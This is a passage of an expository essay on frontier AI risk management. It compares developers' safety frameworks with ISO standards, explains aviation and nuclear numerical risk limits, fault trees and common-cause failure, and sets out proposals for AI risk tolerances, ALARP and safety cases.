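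Most of the frameworks do not define risk. OpenAI refers to "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to some baseline, and Microsoft's wording implies something similar. The choice of baseline matters because increases that look small individually can compound. If each new model raises the risk of an attack by 5% compared with the models already available, ten releases raise it by 63%. Ziosi and colleagues want developers that use marginal risk to state their baseline.

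The standards describe how to search for risks, whereas the frameworks mostly start from a fixed list, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A list is useful for dangers that experts already recognise, but it won't reveal new ones. Meta comes closest to a search, using threat modelling (working out how different people might use a model to cause a catastrophe) and workshops with outside experts to look for emerging risks.

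OpenAI's framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The measurability condition is the most troubling because it can exclude a serious danger that nobody has yet found a way to measure. ISO 31000 lists limited knowledge among the factors to consider when identifying risks, but Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks tended not to mention this factor.

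ISO/IEC 23894, like ISO 31000, bases risk criteria on likelihood and consequences. AI safety frameworks instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger stated safeguards. They seldom explain why a threshold is set where it is or connect it to likelihood and severity. Anthropic explains more than most. It loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. But even within one company, it is unclear whether the same tier means the same risk in biology as in cybersecurity, so a board could be far stricter about one danger than another without knowing it.

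The frameworks rely heavily on model evaluations to analyse risk, but leave unclear how the test results translate into risk. For example, a test might show that a model raises the share of novices who can complete one step in making a toxin from 10% to 30%. To estimate the added risk, the developer would also need to know how many people would try, how many would fail at a later step, and how many people a successful attack would hurt, none of which the test measures.

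Some developers also decide which tests to run by comparing a new model with earlier or similar ones. ISO 14971 allows a manufacturer to reuse the analysis of a similar device, but only after systematically studying how the differences could affect safety. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether AI developers study the differences in this way.

**Evaluating and treating risk.** ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls for comparing risk with the criteria both before and after mitigation. Microsoft is one of the few companies that do this. Meta links its thresholds to three clear outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. The frameworks list many possible safeguards but rarely explain how the company will implement them. OpenAI is an exception, with a plan for choosing safeguards and establishing that they are sufficient. Only some of the frameworks address residual risk. Meta assesses it before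 deployment, and Microsoft considers whether a model's marginal benefits outweigh it.

The missing link between test results and risk is a much more serious gap than a missing definition, which a company could fix in an afternoon. Without that link, nobody can say whether the residual risk is acceptable or how much a safeguard has reduced risk. This gap is also the hardest to fill, and the standards don't explain how to do it for AI.

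### What the frameworks do better

Guide 51 gives detailed instructions for risk analysis, but it has nothing comparable to the initial screening that some AI developers use. Microsoft looks for early indicators of dangerous abilities and tests a model in more depth if it finds them, and Anthropic also starts with a lighter assessment. This lets a developer check many models for many dangers without running the most expensive tests every time.

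Microsoft's and Anthropic's frameworks provide for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address. OpenAI's framework includes third-party evaluations and stress tests, which are also rare in the standards. Google gives models extra software and tools during tests so that the results reflect what users are likely to build with them. The frameworks also describe safeguards that ISO/IEC 23894 mostly lacks, such as misuse filters and staged release.

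The contrast is weaker if product standards are included. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to look for problems after a device goes on sale. The draft European standard has chapters on testing and on monitoring after release, and it defines a "serious incident". Standards can therefore include at least some of these practices, but they are slow to produce. If the draft appears on schedule, it will do so about fifteen months after the committee finalised the text for the Commission, and a developer could release several models in that time.

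### Whether the general standard is sound

A more basic objection is that ISO 31000 is a weak standard, so measuring AI companies against it proves little. Aven and Ylönen (2019), in *The strong power of standards in the safety and risk fields*, used ISO 31000 as their main case. They examined its scientific basis, its consistency and how committees develop and improve standards, and concluded that the growing use of standards was "a serious threat" to progress in the risk and safety fields. They wanted broader and more scientific forums to guide practice. Standards could hinder progress in AI too if a regulator treats compliance as proof of good practice, because companies would then have little reason to look for better methods.

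*The flaws of the ISO 31000 conceptualisation of risk* (Aven, 2017) also criticises the standard's definition of risk. The definition, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", is hard to apply literally. A fire in a drum of solvent would do just as much damage if the manager had been certain it was coming, but on a literal reading that fire would not be a risk.

Participation in standards work can also be uneven. For *Who influences standardisation processes*, Ingvarson (2025) spent about 300 hours in meetings of standards groups between 2020 and 2023, as both a participant and a researcher. One group, which was studying whether ISO 31000 needed revision, had 49 active members from 15 countries, with nearly half the members from the United States and Canada. The five most active members made 46% of the 1,784 contributions Ingvarson counted in its discussions. Fluent English speakers averaged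 2.4 contributions per meeting, and the others averaged 1.0. Members needed a nomination from a national standards body but did not have to meet any formal test of competence.

This is good evidence that a few people dominated the discussion, but weaker evidence that they determined the result, because Ingvarson counted how often people contributed, not whether their proposals reached the text. The group was also advising on whether to revise the standard, not drafting the new edition. All the meetings were online, and Ingvarson warns against generalising from so few groups.

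Similar worries have arisen about the European AI standards. In ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that some AI standards could skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments from such an enquiry would be addressed in the next version, so a serious flaw found at that stage might go uncorrected until then. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the change could undermine consensus.

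The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, received a complaint about transparency and the mix of experts on the committee. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The reply, and its limits

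Defenders have a strong answer to objections about ISO 31000's definition of risk, because the process doesn't depend on it. Guide 51, ISO 14971 and the draft European standard define risk in terms of harm, yet follow much the same steps as ISO 31000. An AI developer can reject ISO 31000's definition and still search for new hazards or assess residual risk. Most of the gaps that Ziosi and colleagues found would remain under either definition.

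Even if five people dominate a standards committee of 49, its members come from many organisations and the public can comment on drafts. A company that writes its own framework can exclude outsiders altogether. This difference is a reason to prefer a standard, though it does not make the committee's work scientific.

Some practitioners consider ISO 31000's vagueness a virtue. *Not your father's risk management*, a safety column in ISHN, calls it the most valuable of all consensus standards because it encourages organisations to think instead of telling them exactly what to do. That is fair praise when the advice is for a willing manager, but it is much less reassuring when a company has a commercial reason to reach a particular answer, because loose wording gives it room to do so. The International Accreditation Forum points out that auditors can measure compliance with related standards,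 such as those on quality and on health and safety, but these audits have the same limit as a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001.

The criticism that the standards have a weak scientific basis is the hardest to answer. Ziosi and colleagues describe the standards as validated through decades of use in high-stakes sectors. That description fits the medical device standard better than ISO/IEC 23894, which was published only in 2023. Even long use does not prove that a standard reduces accidents.

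A process standard is still useful because, if a competent auditor checks compliance, outsiders can be fairly confident that the company looked for hazards, set criteria, assigned responsibility and kept records. They cannot infer that it found every hazard, estimated the risks correctly or chose a reasonable limit. Suppose two developers have identical models, but one accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack and the other accepts 1 in 100. The draft European standard does not specify an acceptable level, so it would not by itself settle which developer is right.

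It would, however, make both developers write down their criteria, and a written limit of 1 in 100 is much easier to challenge than an unstated one, provided someone outside the company can see it. ISO 31000 asks organisations to record and report their results but gives them considerable freedom over who receives the report. For frontier AI, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers commit to disclosing the results of their risk assessments, with clear rules on what they may redact.

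## The case for numerical limits on risk

None of the general standards sets an acceptable level of risk for an AI model. Some researchers propose adding numerical limits. A regulator or, failing that, the developer would set in advance the maximum acceptable probability of a given amount of harm, and the developer would have to show that each model stays within the limit. These researchers point to aviation and nuclear power, where regulators have used numerical limits for decades. In neither industry, however, is a number alone enough to determine whether an aircraft may fly or a reactor may run.

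### One in a billion per flight hour

US regulations require the makers of large passenger aircraft to show that the worse a system failure would be, the less likely it is. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, describes one way to comply in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), though manufacturers may propose another.

The manufacturer lists the aircraft's functions, such as braking and cabin pressure, and works out what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. It then puts each "failure condition" in one of five classes. The class determines the condition's highest acceptable probability per flight hour, averaged over all the hours that aircraft of that type will fly.

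| Class | Typical effect | How often it may happen | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Several times across a number of aircraft of the type | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
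| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | A few times across all aircraft of the type | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Never, in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 1 in a billion or less |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. Systems on Concorde should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

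1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and still uses these values. One of the three inputs was a rough estimate and another was an assumption made for convenience, so the figure is less scientific than it looks. The FAA defends it mainly on the grounds that aircraft designed with these values, along with the FAA's other rules, have been acceptably safe in service.

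The limit applies to each failure condition separately, although writers on AI sometimes quote it as a limit on all catastrophic accidents. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al.) does this, for example. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total, and one failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring. If the aircraft had 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes would be nine. The FAA states that its values are not goals for the accident rate.

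Regulators also won't approve a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If a manufacturer calculates that a bolt will break only once in 10 billion hours, it still isn't allowed to build an aircraft that crashes when the bolt breaks. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but the manufacturer can't use probabilities to argue for it. The single-failure rule is sensible because nobody can test a bolt for 10 billion hours, so the calculation might be wrong by a factor of 1,000 without anyone knowing.

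A backup can fail unnoticed, like the solvent store's sprinkler with its valve shut. The FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical. Where that isn't practical, one acceptable approach is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks to no more than 1 in 1,000. A backup valve that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check every 100 hours. If the main valve fails once in a million hours, the chance of losing both is then about one in a billion per hour.

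The FAA excludes some dangers from its probability calculations. It considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to pilot errors. It sets specific design requirements for emergency exits and lighting because evacuations vary too much to calculate their probability. For complex systems such as software, which engineers cannot test exhaustively, it relies on planned checks during design. Its definition of external events covers lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage.

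Even where the numbers apply, the FAA intends them to support engineering judgement, not replace it. If experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion does not make the design acceptable.

### Safety goals for nuclear reactors

The aviation figure limits how often equipment fails. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started instead from how much danger a power plant adds to the lives of people who live near it.

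For the first two decades of nuclear power, regulators had no method for calculating the probability of an accident. They required wide safety margins and several layers of protection, but never stated how much risk was left. The first full method came with the government's Reactor Safety Study in 1975. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, the commission's expert advisers urged it to adopt numerical goals, and the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the seven years of drafts that followed. The final policy, which the commission issued in 1986, has two numerical objectives:

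- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

The commission considered 0.1% low enough that neighbours would have "no special concern" about living near a reactor. Industry guidance for newer designs, which the commission's staff have endorsed with clarifications, converts the objectives into yearly risks of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer. Those figures imply that an American's ordinary yearly risks are about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500.

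Regulators can't easily check a plant against these objectives directly, because deaths depend on the wind, the number of people nearby and how fast they leave. So they also use targets for events inside the plant. The best-known target is for severe damage to the reactor core, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, to happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. The commission first proposed this figure in 1982 and left it out of the 1986 policy, but in 1990 called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". A country with 100 reactors exactly at the target would have one such accident a century on average. Most of these accidents should not harm the public, because a reactor's containment building is meant to hold in the radioactive material.

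Targets for the release of that material gave the commission more trouble. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years but did not define "large". The staff tried for several years to write a definition. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent, and the commission let them stop. They turned to a target for the containment building, which should fail in no more than one in ten core damage accidents. Since the late 1990s they have also used a guideline of one in 100,000 reactor-years for a large *early* release, which happens before people nearby can leave. The two targets agree with each other:

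1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000 per reactor-year

The failed definition is a useful warning for AI developers, who also measure a substitute for the harm they care about. A substitute can be far stricter or far looser than the original goal, and nobody will know until someone works out how the two are related.

The commission's staff use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough, and whether a proposed new requirement for existing plants would make enough difference. For example, a change that prevents one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years clearly makes enough difference, so the staff would then compare its benefits with its cost. The commission does not use the goals to decide whether a particular plant gets a licence. It ruled this out in 1990 because the risk estimates were too uncertain.

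The goals also omit some harms. The 1983 version excluded sabotage because the commission saw no basis for measuring the risk. Neither objective covers contaminated land, so a plant could meet both and still have a worrying chance of making a town uninhabitable. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the staff offered to explore a policy on damage to property outside the plant, but the commission chose only to update its cost-benefit guidance. As of August 2025, the 1986 policy had not changed.

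### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often such rare accidents happen. The method breaks an accident into smaller failures that happen often enough to count. It uses two kinds of diagram: event trees, which trace a first failure forwards to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which trace a bad outcome back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

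Suppose a reactor loses its normal supply of cooling water once in ten years. An emergency system should then start. It has two channels, each with its own pump and valve, and either can cool the core alone. The event tree starts with the loss of water and splits into two branches, one where the emergency system works and the core stays cool, and one where it fails and the core overheats.

The probability of the second branch comes from a fault tree. The outcome at the top is "no emergency water", which requires channel A *and* channel B to fail. Below that are the causes of each channel's failure. The pump may not start (6 in 100,000), the valve may stick (3 in 100,000) *or* the starting signal may not arrive (1 in 100,000). Engineers add the probabilities of rare causes joined by "or", so each channel fails 1 time in 10,000. They multiply the probabilities of causes joined by "and", provided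 the causes are independent:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

The reactor needs the emergency system once every ten years, so this sequence would damage the core once every billion years, but that reassuring estimate is probably wrong.

The multiplication assumes that the failure of one channel tells us nothing about the other. But the same technician may have fitted the wrong seal in both valves. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent protections at once. If just 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, the chance of losing both that way is:

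1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000

Coinciding independent failures add only about 1 in 100 million. The two channels therefore fail together about once in a million attempts, 100 times as often as the first calculation suggested. The core would overheat once in 10 million years instead of once in a billion.

Adding a third channel barely reduces the risk if the technician fits the wrong seal there too. It cuts the chance that all the channels fail independently from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a trillion, but the 1 in a million chance that they all fail from the shared cause remains. The plant would do better to use a different type of valve in one channel or have different people maintain it.

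Because such causes are easy to miss, the FAA makes manufacturers show that failures are independent. If they cannot, it treats the failures as a single failure, which must not be catastrophic, however improbable it is. The FAA's examples of shared causes include fires, leaking fluids, lost power supplies and sensors that feed several systems. Manufacturers inspect each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. They also study outside events, such as a bursting tyre, and look for mistakes in design or maintenance that could affect several parts.

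Safeguards on an AI model can also fail for the same reason. Suppose a model's training leads it to refuse 99% of dangerous requests, and a separate filter also catches 99%. If the two fail independently, 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests will get past both. But if both are weak in the same rare language, an attacker who uses that language may get through nearly every time.

To complete the assessment of a reactor, engineers add up the frequencies of the accident sequences they have found and compare the total, which leaves out any they missed, with the target.

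### From a stated limit to tests and safeguards

Campos and colleagues want AI developers to work in a similar way. They argue that every developer already accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, but that outsiders cannot tell what that level is. When they wrote in early 2025, no developer had stated its risk tolerance in the way they recommend. If no limit is stated, the risk can grow with each new model without anyone deciding to accept more of it.

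Under their proposal, the developer first states its risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and an amount of harm over a period of time. If the harm is hard to measure, the developer can describe a scenario and put a number only on its probability. Their example is a limit of "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The weakness of this second method is that the damage could be anything from one broken substation to a national blackout. They think regulators should ultimately set the tolerance, and developers should do so until then.

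A tolerance is no use to an engineer who needs to know whether to continue training a model on a particular morning. The developer therefore translates it into pairs of measurements:

- A **key risk indicator** is a measurable sign of how dangerous the model or its surroundings have become. The most important is the model's ability, such as its score on a test of hacking skills. Others come from outside the company, such as an increase in criminals' use of AI.
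- A **key control indicator** is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. Examples are how hard it would be to steal the model, and how many times a month users trick it into ignoring its safety rules.

In each pair, if the risk indicator reaches a certain threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold. Risk modelling, including event trees and fault trees, connects the two thresholds to the tolerance. Once the developer has set any two of the three, the third follows.

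In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must protect it at security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The security level comes from a published scale of how hard a model is to steal. They do not show the arithmetic, but with some invented numbers it could run as follows.

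Suppose that experts study a model that scores 60% and conclude that, if criminals stole it, they would have a 20% chance of causing $500 million in damage within the year. To stay below 1%, the developer must keep the yearly chance of theft below 5%, because:

5% × 20% = 1%

With ordinary security, the chance of theft is 10%, so the risk is 2% and the developer is over its limit. Level 3 security reduces the chance of theft to 3% and the risk to 0.6%, so the developer may continue.

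The next model scores 80%, and the experts raise their estimate of the damage from 20% to 50%. With the same security, the risk is now 1.5%. The developer would have to cut the chance of theft below 2%. If it cannot, Campos and colleagues say it must pause development until it can.

The 1% has to cover every route to the damage, not only theft. They compare it to a budget that the developer divides between different abilities and the harms that go with them. If customer misuse of the first model through the company's own website adds another 0.5%, the total is 1.1% and that model is over the limit too.

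Most of this work can happen before the final training run. The developer can predict roughly how capable a model will be from the computing power it plans to use, and start building safeguards then. Campos and colleagues favour doing the work early because strong security takes a long time to build and the pressure to release a finished model makes it harder to insist on safeguards. The developer still has to measure both indicators during training and after release, since a model can become more dangerous when people connect it to new tools.

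This proposal fills the biggest gap that Ziosi and colleagues found in the companies' frameworks, the missing link between test results and risk. It also makes it easier to decide to pause, because the company agreed to the rule before it knew which model would break it. But the proposal depends on the accuracy of estimates like the 20%. If the true chance of damage were 60%, the first model's risk would be 1.8%, nearly twice the limit, even though both indicators showed no problem.

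Campos and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the field lacks a detailed understanding of how AI would cause harm in the real world, and that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given control keeps risk within a tolerance. They also expect that once a model is capable of serious harm, tests of its ability will no longer provide reassurance, and the developer will need positive evidence that it will not cause such harm. In early 2025, they knew of no method that could provide strong evidence of this kind for large language models.

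A limit on harm also restricts what counts as a remedy. The 2026 review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* does not classify insurance or risk acceptance as mitigation, because neither reduces the harm.

### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

Members of the same group have since tried to produce the estimates that the proposal needs. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break the risk from attackers into four factors:

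yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They estimate each factor first without AI and then with it. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The yearly damage is $20 million. If AI raises the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per success by 20% each, and the success rate from 2% to 3%, the damage rises to about $52 million. That is 2.6 times as much, though none of the four changes looks alarming by itself. A developer that tests only whether its model makes attacks more likely to succeed would miss about two-thirds of the increase.

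There is little data on harm from AI, so most of the numbers come from experts. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. A computer then picks a value for every factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible outcomes, from which the developer can estimate the chance that damage exceeds a given amount. A limit such as Campos and colleagues' 1% needs this spread rather than just an average, because a risk with a low average can still include a small chance of an enormous loss.

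The experts also estimate how each factor would change with a model's score on a standard test. The developer can then use a new model's score to estimate the factors without consulting the experts again. This stops working once models can solve every task in the test, because two models with perfect scores may differ a great deal in what they can do outside it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine types of cyberattack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one type, discussed their disagreements and then estimated it again. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert reviewed the answers for implausible values.

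In seven of the nine cases, the best AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage. The estimates were much higher still for a future AI that could reliably complete every task in the two tests the researchers used. All four factors contributed to the increase, and no single one was the main cause across the nine cases. Neither unskilled nor skilled attackers consistently gained more from AI.

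These results are estimates of damage, and they are less certain for some factors than for others. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. Their estimates also varied more for harder test tasks, which is a problem because the most capable models matter most for safety. The language models gave probabilities similar to the humans' but often predicted smaller increases in quantities, and they were more confident. A developer that relied on them could therefore conclude too easily that it was within its limit.

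Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions yet. They published the figures so that experts could identify exactly where they disagree, which is easier with numbers than with words. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may have very different things in mind, but if one expects 200 attackers and the other expects 2,000, they know what to investigate. People can also notice when a numerical prediction is wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays the same, the model needs revision.

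The method works best for harms with a clear sequence of steps. Murray and colleagues intend it for cyberattacks, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, but do not claim that it suits slow, widespread effects such as job losses.

### Limits that guide decisions without making them

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also want numerical limits on risk but would give them a smaller role in decisions. They recommend that developers use the limits mainly to set capability thresholds, then base release decisions primarily on those thresholds.

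Suppose a developer decides that a model may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people by no more than 1 in 10,000. The developer would then work out how a model's abilities could lead to such an attack. It might find that a model that can explain published laboratory methods adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance, while one that can also guide a beginner through every failed experiment adds 1 in 2,000. The capability threshold should fall between those two levels of ability. The developer would then test each new model for its ability to guide beginners instead of estimating the risk of an attack every time.

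This approach has a precedent in nuclear power, where US regulators use the safety goals to decide what to require of plants in general. It also avoids a mistake that Koessler and colleagues see in current practice. They found that companies mostly set thresholds by asking whether an ability *could* lead to a catastrophe, without asking how likely that was. Such a threshold can be too strict if, for example, attackers have no access to the model.

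Proponents of numerical risk limits give several reasons for them. Such a limit applies to the harm itself, while a threshold based on an AI system's capabilities might restrict something harmless. If the limits for different dangers use the same unit, such as expected deaths, a company can see whether it is spending most of its effort on the smaller danger. A limit set in advance is also harder to loosen after a disappointing result. Finally, a limit leaves the company free to find cheaper or better safeguards, while a rule that prescribes a particular safeguard may soon be out of date.

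A major argument against letting a numerical limit decide whether an AI model is released is that risk estimates are too unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers have a limited understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who might want to attack and how.

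A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes this easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate different parts of the risk. For a biological attack, one assessor could estimate how much a model helps with acquiring the material and another how much it helps with releasing it. This would make it harder for any one person to steer the total below the limit. Regulators could also check the estimates or require companies to involve outsiders.

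Two limits with very different numbers can allow about the same risk if they cover different dangers. American regulators once had separate limits for three dangers from a rocket launch: flying debris, toxic gas and the blast. Each was 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total risk allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, even though the number in the rule more than tripled.

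A limit also has to cover the right period. A one-year limit suits a company's budget, but it would miss a biological attack that somebody might need several years to develop with a model's help. For dangers that already exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase that AI causes. They want this increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Choosing the baseline is harder, because if every company counts only what it adds to the harm it expects from reckless competitors, every company can use the others to justify being reckless.

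Other industries don't provide an obvious number to copy. Many regulators accept a risk of death for an individual of about 1 in a million per year, apparently because they borrowed the figure from each other. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Two companies could therefore both promise to be "as safe as other industries" and choose limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

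The two proposals are similar in daily practice. In both, staff test what a model can do and compare the result with a threshold derived from a limit on risk. They differ on what should happen when the estimated risk is over the limit but the company doubts the estimate. In the invented example of the stolen model, the more capable version had a risk of 1.5% against a limit of 1%. Under Campos and colleagues' proposal, development stops until security improves. Koessler and colleagues would treat the 1.5% as one consideration among several. The company might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, but it could still go ahead if it had good reasons to think the estimate was unreliable.

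Practice in aviation and nuclear power is closer to Koessler and colleagues' view, since regulators in both industries combine the numbers with judgement. But regulators there make most of the judgements, and in aviation these often make the rules stricter than the numbers alone would. An AI company gains from disregarding its own estimate, and is most likely to do so when a valuable model is ready for release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a regulator could have the power to veto such a decision, which would remove much of the danger. In a country without such a regulator, a limit that only informs the company's decision may not restrain the company much.

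## The case for requiring developers to argue that a system is safe

British workplace safety law requires the operator of a factory, mine or reactor to keep reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Meeting a numerical limit is not enough if a cheap change would make the operation much safer. The operator must also show that it has met the ALARP standard. On the most hazardous sites it does so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some researchers want frontier AI developers to write safety cases too, and a few developers have begun to try.

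### As low as reasonably practicable

The meaning of ALARP comes mainly from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk must be weighed against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The mine's owner could refuse a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count.

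The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the rule, interprets the judgment as creating a bias towards safety. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a measure whose costs exceed its benefits, but under ALARP a company must adopt it unless the costs are grossly higher. HSE does not consider whether a particular company can afford the measure. If several measures pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

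Extreme cases don't need a calculation. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says £1 million is obviously too much to spend to save five workers from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. Most other cases don't need a calculation either, because inspectors compare what a company does with established good practice and treat that as the minimum. Calculations matter most for complex or new technology, where there may be no good practice to follow.

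For those cases, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a guide for its inspectors of hazardous sites, uses a ratio:

disproportion factor = cost per death prevented ÷ value of preventing a death

The guide sets the value of preventing a death at about £1 million. That figure dates from around 2001, and inflation alone would roughly double it today. The company must adopt the measure if the factor is 1 or less, and perhaps even if it is 2. If the risk is close to the highest level HSE tolerates, the company can refuse only if the factor is at least 10. Between these cases, inspectors use their judgement.

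Take the sprinkler in the solvent store, which cut serious fires from one in 2,000 years to one in 20,000. Suppose that such a fire would kill ten of the forty people next door, and that the sprinkler costs £450,000 to buy and run for 20 years. Over that time it prevents:

10 deaths × (1/2,000 − 1/20,000) per year × 20 years = 0.09 deaths

Each death prevented therefore costs £5 million, so the factor is 5 at the old value of £1 million and 2.5 at £2 million. The sprinkler would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since preventing 0.09 deaths is worth only £90,000, or £180,000 at the higher value. Under ALARP the factory would probably have to install it, because a fire that kills ten people once in 2,000 years is near the top of what HSE tolerates. If the sprinkler cost £2 million, the factor would be 22, or 11 at the higher value, and the factory could probably refuse to install it.

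### The limits on either side

HSE's limits come from the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. The inquiry's inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public and Parliament could debate them. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and still want it reduced where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it more or less as it is.

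HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended this approach to other industries.

| Risk | Level per year | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | Intolerable above this, with rare exceptions |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Intolerable above this |
| Death of any individual | 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable below this |
| An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable above this |

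If a risk is intolerable, the activity has to change or stop, whatever its benefits. If the risk falls between the intolerable and broadly acceptable levels, the operator must reduce it until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE acknowledges that the limits on risk to individuals "rarely bite". It based them on the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries keep risks well below them, so in practice it is mostly the ALARP duty that requires operators to reduce risk.

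The limits are not law, but Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, report that hazardous sites that use their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict. In their work as safety consultants, Stanley and colleagues often saw companies confuse the limits for one person's risk with those for accidents that kill many people. The same confusion would be serious in AI. If there were a 1 in 100 chance each year of an AI disaster that killed a million of the world's eight billion people, the average person's risk of dying in it would be only 1 in 800,000 a year, close to the level HSE calls broadly acceptable.

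As an accident with many deaths, the same disaster would be far over any limit in the table. HSE's table has only one figure for such accidents, but as Stanley and colleagues explain, its later guidance extends that figure in inverse proportion, so that an accident that kills ten times as many people may happen only a tenth as often. For a million deaths, this gives:

1/5,000 × 50/1,000,000 = 1/100,000,000 per year

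HSE did not intend the figure to be extended 20,000-fold. It comes from a cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged that, after improvements, the risk to people living around the installations was just tolerable. HSE says its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The figure also covers a single site, whereas many companies develop AI and their risks add up.

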